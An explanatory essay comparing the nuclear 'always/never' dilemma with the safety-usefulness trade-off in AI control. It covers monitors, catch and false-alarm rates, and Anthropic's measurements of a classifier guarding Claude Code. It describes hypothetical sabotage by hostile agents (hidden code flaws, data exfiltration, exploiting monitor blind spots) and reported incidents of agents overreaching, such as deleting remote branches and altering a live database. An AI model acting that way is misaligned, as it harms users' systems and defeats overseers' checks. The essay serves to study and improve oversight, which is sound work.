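# The Always/Never Dilemma and the Safety-Usefulness Trade-off in AI Control

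## What nuclear command and AI control each have to get right

A state with nuclear weapons requires its forces to ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says that a weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Scholars call the conflict between these two requirements the always/never dilemma.

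Organisations that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, similarly want to allow the agents' useful work while preventing any harmful act. AI control is the study of how to limit the harm such a system can do, assuming it may be working against the people who run it. In both nuclear command and AI control, a check strict enough to stop nearly everything harmful will usually also stop some of what it should allow.

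### The always/never dilemma

In the late 1950s, the demand that the weapons always work meant keeping bombers ready to fly. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, feared a surprise attack on its bases. It therefore aimed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, to keep a third of its aircraft on ground alert at all times, with weapons loaded and crews ready for immediate takeoff. While on alert, these aircraft also had to meet the demand that the weapons never work without authority. Their bombs had to be safe from going off in a crash or a fire, and their crews had to be kept from setting out for a target on their own initiative.

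The phrase "always/never dilemma" comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, cites Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* for it. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a United States Senate committee, explained both halves. The "always" half matters because deterrence depends on adversaries believing that the arsenal would still work after the worst attack they could mount. An adversary who thought a clever first strike would disable the arsenal would have a strong incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis, so a force that only looks unreliable can make war more likely. The "never" half matters because a single mistaken detonation might begin an escalation that nobody could stop.

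Feaver described several safeguards against such a mistake. Sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the weapon goes through the spin, gravity and altitude changes of a real delivery, so a bomb stays inert if it is dropped or bumped. Authentication procedures let a crew check that an order comes from the national command. Some weapons also carry a coded lock.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear force. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders had required the military commands to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, whether the United States struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. At the same time, the commands were never to have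 a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan wrote that they had "been asked to do the impossible". He thought the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and he attributed their failures to the limits of what any organisation can achieve in safety rather than to incompetence.

Meeting both demands is difficult for two reasons. First, "always" and "never" are absolutes, and no large organisation performs any task without error for decades. Sagan's passage is mostly about this difficulty. Second, the two demands conflict, so a measure that improves performance on one can worsen performance on the other. Feaver pressed this point on the senators. More money and better training can reduce the first difficulty, but the second requires someone to choose which error to risk. Feaver thought no single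 best answer exists, because the right balance changes with technology and the state of the world.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a "trilemma". The third demand is that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than they control ordinary ones. Some measures that secured civilian control made the always/never dilemma worse.

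### Positive and negative control

Specialists divide the measures into positive and negative control. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) defines positive control, which serves the Always requirement, as the president's ability to reliably order nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack. Negative control, which serves the Never requirement, means that nobody can use the forces without direct presidential authorisation, and that no accident or breakdown in communications can set them off. The American term "use control" covers both. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines it as the systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" unauthorised detonation. The word "delaying" implies that "never" is a goal and that a real device may only postpone an unauthorised detonation.

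Neither kind of control concerns whether an order is wise. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want From the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, complains that most of the effort has gone into carrying out the president's decision, whatever it is, and much less into making sure that the decision is rational and well informed. The two kinds of control also don't always trade off. Blair and colleagues judged the risks of both kinds of failure to be unnecessarily high, and blamed neglected communications and a strategy that leaned towards early launch. An organisation that is bad at both tasks can improve at one without making the other worse.

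The vocabulary has a trap in it. In older American usage "positive control" named a system for turning bombers back. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from 1958, explains the procedure, which the Air Force then called "Fail Safe":

1. On warning of an attack, the alert bombers take off at once, before anyone knows whether the warning is real.
2. They fly towards their targets as far as a fixed point on the route.
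3. A crew that has received the "go" word by then continues. A crew that has heard nothing goes home.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the same procedure to the public, adding that a crew that received the order still had to check it with its base. The Strategic Air Command called the system "Positive Control" (Burr 2010). "Positive" here refers to the explicit message required for an attack. Without that message the attack does not go ahead, which makes the system a negative control by the definitions of Blair and colleagues. The Department of Defense uses the phrase in another, broader sense when it describes its task as keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Readers of the older documents have to work out which sense the writer meant.

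The bomber procedure is also an early example of a measure that affected both requirements. It helped the Always requirement because aircraft already in the air could not be destroyed on the ground, and the Never requirement because a false alarm no longer committed anyone to an attack, whereas a missile could not be called back. But it also weakened the Always requirement, because a bomber that did not receive the "go" word would turn for home despite a valid order. In Air Force tests over the preceding months, the word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft. At that rate about one bomber in twenty would have turned back in a real war, and the tests were run in peacetime, with nobody attacking the transmitters. The Air Force expected to come close to 100 percent before long.

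The memorandum went too far in promising that the bombers could take off "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. The safeguard was an instruction to the crew. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot who recalled that no electronic interlock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

### How a lock can defeat its owner

A coded lock closes that gap, but it can also prevent a launch the president would want. The American version, the permissive action link, keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. It protects against a thief, and against an officer who decides to start a war alone. But Narang (2019) explains in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that communications are vulnerable, and a central authority may not be able to send codes at the height of a war. An attack could cut the links between the capital and a loyal missile crew whose weapon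 is intact and whose president would certainly have wanted it used. Without the code, that crew could no more use the weapon than a thief could.

One remedy is to authorise use in advance. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to obtain a specific decision from the president. Feaver and Geers point out that such an arrangement cannot work if somebody else holds the code that unlocks the weapons, because its purpose is to cover the case where contact with political leaders has broken down. The commander must already have everything needed to give a legitimate order, and so can also give an illegitimate one that looks genuine to everyone further down the chain. The remedy therefore strengthens the Always side at the expense of the Never side, where the only remaining safeguard against such an order is the commander's integrity.

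Arceneaux notes that heavy oversight of nuclear forces guards against unwanted use but lengthens their response time, which leaves an arsenal more exposed to an enemy who strikes first at the weapons or the leadership.

Every such system therefore needs a default rule for what happens when no instructions arrive. Narang contrasts forces that "fail safe", which cannot fire without central input, with forces that "fail deadly", which remain usable by whoever holds them. A state can change its default over time, and Narang thinks most nuclear states do. According to Narang, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would probably give units in the field the ability to use some of them early in a war with India.

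### AI control

The first AI systems that most people used produced text or images and left the user to act on them. An AI agent is given a task by its operator, the company or office that deploys it, and works through the steps itself. For example, it might read a company's code, rewrite part of it, run the tests and install the result. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, identify this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

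In AI control, sabotage is harm that an agent does on purpose while appearing to do its job. The agent might leave a hidden weakness in code it was asked to repair, copy confidential data to an outside machine, or spoil a safety test so that a dangerous system passes. An honest mistake can have the same consequences, but an agent that means to do harm can choose when to act and try to make the act look ordinary.

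The worry behind this is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misalignment among the factors that make a loss of control more likely. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. It would require a system with certain capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them harmfully.

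*AI Control*, from Redwood Research, the organisation that introduced this line of research, defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned". The test is whether the system could get past the checks if it tried, regardless of whether it would want to.

Nuclear forces already combine the two approaches for their own staff. The Department of Defense screens people for loyalty, judgement and reliability before it lets them near a nuclear weapon. It also applies a two-person rule, so that even someone who has passed the screening is not alone with one. Screening corresponds roughly to trying to make AI systems trustworthy, and the two-person rule to AI control.

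An agent is "untrusted" if its operator cannot show that it isn't hostile, whether or not the operator believes it is. Redwood Research expects this to become harder to show, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test proves less. The work is still valuable. Casper and Mindermann report that organisations are actively trying out autonomous agents, though doubts about their reliability, security and trustworthiness hold back adoption. They also report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. An operator in this position can give up the benefit, accept the risk, or, as in AI control, use the agent under checks.

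Researchers judge a set of checks by its safety, meaning how little harm a hostile agent could do under it, and its usefulness, meaning how much of the agent's good work it preserves. Either is trivial to achieve alone. An agent that nobody switches on is perfectly safe, as is a disassembled warhead, and if nobody checks an agent's actions, none of its good work is lost to the checks.

### Four outcomes and the words for them

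Each action an AI agent attempts is either harmful or harmless, and the checks either stop it or let it through. That gives four outcomes, each with a nuclear counterpart.

| The act | What the checks do | Outcome for an AI agent | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Stop it | Catch: the sabotage fails | An attempt at unauthorised use, or an accident, ends without a detonation |
| Harmful | Let it through | Miss: the Never requirement fails | A weapon detonates by accident or without authority |
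| Harmless | Stop it | False alarm: the Always requirement fails | A proper order goes out and the weapon does not work |
| Harmless | Let it through | Useful work gets done | A proper order goes out and the weapon works |

The match in the table is inexact, because the nuclear column divides acts by authority and the AI column divides them by harm. An authorised nuclear strike is just as destructive as an unauthorised one. A nuclear detonation is also impossible to overlook, whereas AI sabotage that gets past the checks may stay hidden for months or forever.

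In AI control, checking usually begins with a monitor, a person or program that examines the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. A flag may block the action outright or lead to an audit, a careful and expensive examination, usually by a person, that determines whether the action was harmful. Even when the auditor clears the action, a false alarm delays the work and uses up the auditor's time.

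To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose that an agent performs 10,000 acts in a week and that 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all acts that are harmful, is 0.1 percent. The monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful acts and 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its catch rate, the share of harmful acts that it flags, is 80 percent, and its miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless acts that it flags, is about 2 percent. Because this rate is a share of harmless acts rather than of flags, it can be low even when most flags are false, as 200 of the 208 are here.

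Most monitors score how suspicious each act is, and the operator picks the threshold, the score at which the monitor flags an act. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, and the monitor now flags 9 of the harmful acts and 600 of the harmless ones. The catch rate has risen to 90 percent and the false-alarm rate to about 6 percent. Each such pair of rates is an operating point. The operator has caught one more harmful act but interrupted 400 more harmless ones, and the monitor is no better than before.

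Whether the operator can do this depends on the audit budget, the share of the agent's work that the operator has the people, time and computing power to audit. With a budget of 1 percent, auditors could examine 100 acts in the week, fewer than half the number flagged even at the higher threshold.

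## Stating the two requirements as numbers

An operator who knows a monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate still has to decide which rates are good enough. American weapon designers faced a similar decision in the late 1950s. They had concluded that no nuclear weapon could be completely safe, so they had to decide how small a chance of accidental detonation would count as "never".

### "Never" as a probability

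The first proposals were loose by later standards. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts them from inside Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. One Defense Department study assumed that Americans would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters such as earthquakes. It therefore recommended a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per year for the accidental explosion of a hydrogen bomb, and 1 in 125 per year for an atomic bomb. A second study put the chance that a single weapon in storage would explode accidentally at 1 in 10 million over its lifetime. But for weapons loaded onto aircraft, it gave a 1 in 5 chance that a hydrogen bomb would explode accidentally in any decade, and treated the accidental explosion of an atomic bomb as certain.

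By the late 1960s, different agencies were calculating the risk in incompatible ways. Some estimated how likely a weapon was to detonate if an accident happened. Others multiplied that figure by the chance of an accident, so a fragile weapon could pass because crashes were rare. A published figure might cover one weapon or all of them, over a year or a lifetime.

Carl Walske, the Defense Department official responsible for atomic energy, set the units in a letter of 14 March 1968. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the wording of the limits, which engineers call the Walske criteria. Walske also required every weapon to be "one-point safe". The table lists all four limits. The pre-arm signal in the table is an early step in deliberately preparing a weapon for use.

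| Condition | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000 | exposure or accident |
| After the pre-arm signal, where a premature detonation would endanger the delivery aircraft | 1 in 1,000 | no unit given |
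| The high explosive goes off at a single point (one-point safety) | 1 in 1,000,000 | such an event |

One-point safety concerns the conventional explosive around the nuclear material. In a proper detonation, this explosive goes off in a precise pattern that compresses the material. A crash or fire is more likely to set it off at a single point, and the weapon must be designed so that a nuclear explosion is then extremely unlikely. In 1966, a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the weapons detonated when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

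The limit for normal conditions applies to each weapon over its lifetime. The second limit applies to each accident, so a designer cannot meet it by pointing out that accidents are rare. If a country owns 30,000 weapons, each exactly at the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them detonates during its lifetime is about 30,000 in a billion, or 3 in 100,000. Forty accidents at one in a million each would add another 4 in 100,000.

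The criteria cover only malfunctioning components and give no figure for a person who deliberately arms a weapon without authority. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), an instruction on nuclear weapon surety, states the rule for that case only in words. It requires measures to "prevent" deliberate arming or launching except under war orders or at the direction of competent authority. Engineers can study how often a switch fails, but an officer who means to start a war chooses the moment and the method. A hostile AI agent resembles the officer more than the switch, so controlling it belongs to the harder part of "never", which the nuclear criteria do not quantify.

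### "Always" as reliability and response time

Designers state the Always requirement for a weapon as its reliability, the probability that it works as intended after a proper order. To estimate this, engineers withdraw a sample of weapons from the stockpile each year, take them apart and test the components. They rebuild some of these weapons with inert material and instruments in place of the nuclear parts, then drop them from aircraft or fly them on missiles. The United States no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests, so no single test covers the whole sequence from order to explosion. Engineers combine partial test results with computer models, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories report their judgement of each warhead type every year.

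To meet "always", the warhead must work, the order must arrive, and the aircraft or missile must reach its target. In the Air Force's 1958 tests, 95 percent of bombers received the "go" word. If, for illustration, 90 percent of those bombers reached their targets and 98 percent of their bombs worked, the chance of success for each bomber would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84 percent. Planners can compensate by sending a second bomber to the same target, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 97 percent if the two fail independently. Adding weapons therefore helps a force meet "always" but makes "never" harder to meet, because each extra weapon could also go off by accident.

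The other half of the requirement is speed. A readiness target usually specifies a share of the force and a time. For example, the Strategic Air Command aimed to keep a third of its bombers ready for immediate takeoff. Commanders can check such a target directly by calling an alert and timing the crews, but no similar drill can show that a weapon will not detonate in a crash it has never been through.

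### How many clean tests each requirement needs

A short calculation shows the difference between the two requirements. Suppose a device fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made that run less than 5 percent likely, so the largest value they keep satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure.

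| Failure rate to be ruled out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (95 percent reliability) | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion |

A testing programme can run 59 trials. If one fails, the programme can still support the same 95 percent reliability by extending to 93 trials with no further failures. But nobody can crash or burn three million nuclear weapons, and the United States has never owned more than a few tens of thousands.

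Real accidents provide very little evidence that weapons meet the Walske limit. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than thirty further accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If we treat these as 35 clean trials, the upper bound on the chance of detonation per accident is about 8 percent, some 80,000 times the limit. The bound should be even higher for the weapons that entered service in the late 1950s, which had the nuclear material sealed inside. In the early accidents, that material was still separate from the rest of the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was not possible.

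The calculation also assumes that conditions in the trials resemble those the device will face. That is roughly true of a flight test, which follows a planned route, but accidents vary too much for the assumption to hold. A safety group that Sandia formed in about 1968 concluded that it could not meaningfully estimate the odds, because there had been too few accidents and too many different ones were possible. When its engineers burned and crushed components, they found that several basic assumptions were false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impact forced switches closed.

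Designers therefore began to base the case for "never" on physical properties that would keep a weapon safe across whole classes of accident, including ones nobody had foreseen. For example, if a part needed for detonation reliably melts before the barriers that isolate the firing circuits fail, engineers don't need to predict the exact course of a fire. They still have to test the melting points, but that takes far fewer trials than reproducing every possible fire.

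They also divided the problem between subsystems. If two safety subsystems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 tests of each subsystem without a failure could support the separate figures, whereas testing the whole system to the same standard would take about three million. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. A single cause that defeats both subsystems would leave the combined risk near one in a thousand, and tests of each subsystem alone might never reveal it. The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests on an engineering argument, which is weaker evidence than a million trials would be. Weaver points out that most designers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their weapons were safe, until accidents and experiments exposed the flaws.

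### Measuring the usefulness of a checked agent

An operator of AI agents can measure usefulness in several ways, and a set of checks may score well on one measure and poorly on another. The most direct measure compares the share of tasks the agent completes under the checks with the share it completes without them. This comes closest to what the operator wants, but it counts a task finished a week late as a success.

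The false-alarm rate is quicker to measure, because every harmless act adds to the evidence, but it can understate how often the checks interrupt work. If a task consists of 50 harmless acts, each with the 2 percent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of finishing it without an interruption is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Almost two thirds of such tasks would stop at least once.

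The effect of an interruption on usefulness depends on what happens next. If the check blocks the act, the agent may find another legitimate way to finish, or it may have to give up. If the act goes to an auditor, the main drawback is delay, the closest counterpart to response time in nuclear command. Suppose each audit takes half an hour. The 200 false alarms in the earlier example would then take 100 hours of work a week, and the delay would grow every week if the operator had only one auditor. Separately, a monitor that rereads everything an agent writes adds computing costs for every act, including the ones it passes.

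An operator could combine these into a single target, such as completing at least 95 percent of the tasks the agent would complete unchecked, within a day and with at most 20 percent more computing. Setting these figures is a business decision, but without them the operator can't tell whether a stricter check reduces usefulness too much.

### Measuring safety over a deployment

Researchers can measure the catch rate by staging harmful acts and counting how many the monitor flags. But the rate counts all harmful acts equally, so a monitor could catch a hundred trivial ones, miss the theft of a customer database and still score 99 percent. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company assesses newly identified risks by severity as well as likelihood.

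An operator learns more from the chance that any serious harm gets through during the whole deployment, which can be high even when the miss rate is low. If the monitor misses a share *m* of harmful acts and the agent makes *k* attempts with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. At a miss rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. Keeping it to 1 percent over 100 attempts would require a monitor that misses no more than about 1 harmful act in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, researchers would need about 30,000 staged attempts without a single miss to support that miss rate.

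This calculation assumes that the agent keeps running after the monitor catches it. Suppose instead that an auditor confirms each catch at once and the operator then shuts the agent down. A harmful act can then succeed only if it comes before the first catch, so with the 20 percent miss rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20 percent, however many the agent had planned. If the operator only blocked each caught act and let the agent carry on, the chance over ten attempts would be 89 percent.

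A hostile agent can make either calculation wrong. It may attempt only the acts that the monitor is worst at recognising, so the average catch rate overstates the protection. An agent that finds a blind spot can also use it again, so one success makes the next more likely. The reliability of a measured catch rate therefore depends on how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones, just as the reliability of a weapon's test results depends on how closely the tests resemble real accidents.

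All of these figures are conditional on the agent being hostile. AI control leaves out the chance of hostility, just as the Walske criteria leave out the chance of the accident. An operator who put the chance of hostility at 1 percent might be tempted to multiply by it and report a risk of 0.6 percent instead of 63 percent. Agencies in the 1960s did much the same when they counted the rarity of crashes towards a weapon's safety.

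### Deciding which demand gives way

No available monitor may meet both targets. For example, a monitor might be able to reach a catch rate of 99 percent or a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but not both at once. Besides setting the targets, someone has to decide in advance which one to relax in that case, or the person on duty will have to decide under pressure.

The Walske criteria contain such a decision, and it changes with the situation. Under the definitions that Ullrich reproduces, a weapon must remain reliable through normal conditions but is not expected to remain fully reliable in abnormal ones. A bomb may therefore become a dud after a crash as long as it does not detonate, so "never" takes priority over "always". The priority shifts once the pre-arm signal has arrived, when the limit on a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft is a thousand times looser than the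 limit for an accident.

Cold War priorities in the wider command system leaned towards "always". According to Davis, the operational default was launch under attack, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still on their way, although policymakers had not intended this. The military argued that nobody could be certain the command system would still work after the missiles landed. The Army showed the same preference in the late 1950s, when it objected that an extra safety switch proposed by Sandia's engineers would make missile warheads less reliable. The Department of Defense's current manual on weapon system safety, *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), forbids decisions about safety, security or control that ignore the effect on the other two, but it does not rank the three.

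In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that explicitly ranks the two requirements. If a model cannot complete a task without breaking the code, it must fail the task rather than look for a way around the rules. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* explains that a violation counts as a failure even if it helped the model reach its goal. A measure of usefulness that only counts completed tasks would reward an agent for evading a check, whereas Microsoft's rule would count that task as a failure.

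Microsoft gives "never" strict priority in matters of human control and allows a trade-off elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the requirements that neither the company deploying a model nor its users can override, including that the model accept shutdown, stay within its authorised task, not give itself more access and leave its actions visible to auditors. For other requests, the model should, under Microsoft's code, weigh possible harm against the downside of refusing something legitimate, considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be. Microsoft accepts that its models may lose some "generality, autonomy or capability" under this approach, as Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) reports.

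Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft code at publication and planned to revise it before using it from 2027. The company calls it a "north star" and concedes that written objectives cannot guarantee how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Microsoft has begun to turn the code into measurements, with an initial set of 15 behaviours that evaluators break down into traits they can score, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In one scenario, they check whether a model stops a file transfer without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. Such tests can show whether a model has learned the rule but not that a hostile model would obey it, so an operator who shares Microsoft's priorities still needs outside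 checks that stop the task when the model won't.

The difference from Cold War practice depends a good deal on how much harm comes from failing to act. When an AI agent gives up on a task, a person can usually finish it later, whereas Cold War planners feared that a retaliation delayed by an hour might never happen. Davis thinks this fear should no longer determine the requirement, and proposes that planners assume a response to a surprise attack could wait many hours. The president would then have time to deliberate, and launch under attack would remain an option only during extreme alert.

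## Measuring catches and false alarms on working AI agents

The examples so far have used invented rates. In March and August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measured rates for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. The figures cover both misses and false alarms, and they compare an automatic monitor with people doing the same job. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the figures depend heavily on how it ran each test.

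### Permission prompts and the classifier

At a permission prompt, the agent stops, shows the command it intends to run, and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. The user acts as the monitor in Manual mode, where these prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The prompts guard mainly against overreach, where an agent trying to do what the user asked goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic's March report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another tried to change a live database.

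Users approved 93 percent of prompts in March. Anthropic's August report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97 percent, which the company took as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless, as Anthropic grants, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. At the base rate of 0.1 percent in the earlier example, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, but a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous. Measuring whether users catch dangerous commands requires a test that includes such commands.

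In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March and made the default on most subscriptions in August, a classifier decides in the user's place. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". This one is a language model that runs separately from the agent. An action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules let some actions run without review. They include reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can inspect the changes later.
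2. For other actions, the classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a wrong decision. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in.

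Because of the last step, a false alarm usually means one more attempt rather than a halt.

### The March tests

Anthropic ran the classifier on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real overreaching actions that employees had refused at the time or that were flagged later. It also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data to outsiders.

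| | False alarms in ordinary work (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Each row is an operating point. The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. By the earlier calculation, this raises the chance of finishing a task of 50 harmless actions without a false alarm from about 1 percent to 82 percent. The second stage also lets more overreach through, because it can remove a block but never add one.

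The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Seventeen percent of 52 is 9 actions, and a range of true miss rates could plausibly have produced 9 misses. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for small samples like this one. For an observed share *p* in *n* trials, its 95 percent limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

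With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval runs from 9.4 to 29.7 percent, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one overreaching action in eleven to three in ten. By the same formula, the false-alarm rate lies between about 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and the miss rate for synthetic leaks between about 4 and 7 percent. Anthropic explains that the important sample, the 52 overreaching actions, is so small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

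The first stage's 6.6 percent miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52 actions, since 3 would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't explain the figure. Adding the second stage increased the measured misses by five or six actions.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. A person or another check had already noticed all of them. If overreach that escapes notice is also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier that received different information. A monitor tends to do better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

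Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

A false-alarm rate also depends on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7, which is about 1 percent of the actions reviewed but 0.07 percent of all actions. Anthropic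 describes its 10,000 actions only as employees' tool calls and does not state whether they include actions that skip the classifier, so its 0.4 percent is hard to compare with either figure.

Someone also has to decide which refusals were false alarms. OpenAI measured its reviewer against requests that users had approved. If users approved dangerous commands by reflex, some of the apparent false alarms were catches.

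### A thousand testers

For the August report, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

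The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. It therefore blocked the other 137 commands that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
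| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this wide. The 95 percent interval is about 12 to 16 percent for the testers and 87 to 91 percent for the classifier. The classifier's interval is less trustworthy because Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used. If it used only a few dozen, many of the 1,053 trials repeated a command, and the classifier would tend to give the same result each time, so the trials would contain less information than 1,053 independent ones.

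The testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and don't show that individual testers got worse. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show it.

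The setting probably made the testers more careful in some ways and less careful in others. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care. But these testers were working on somebody else's code, and a developer whose own database was at stake might have read the prompt more closely.

Inattention also seems common in developers' own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent reported that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and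 gives no catch rate, but it makes it harder to dismiss the study described above as a product of its artificial setting.

Reviewers need adequate information as well as attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents mishandled files, identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, so their task may have been easier than a real user's often is.

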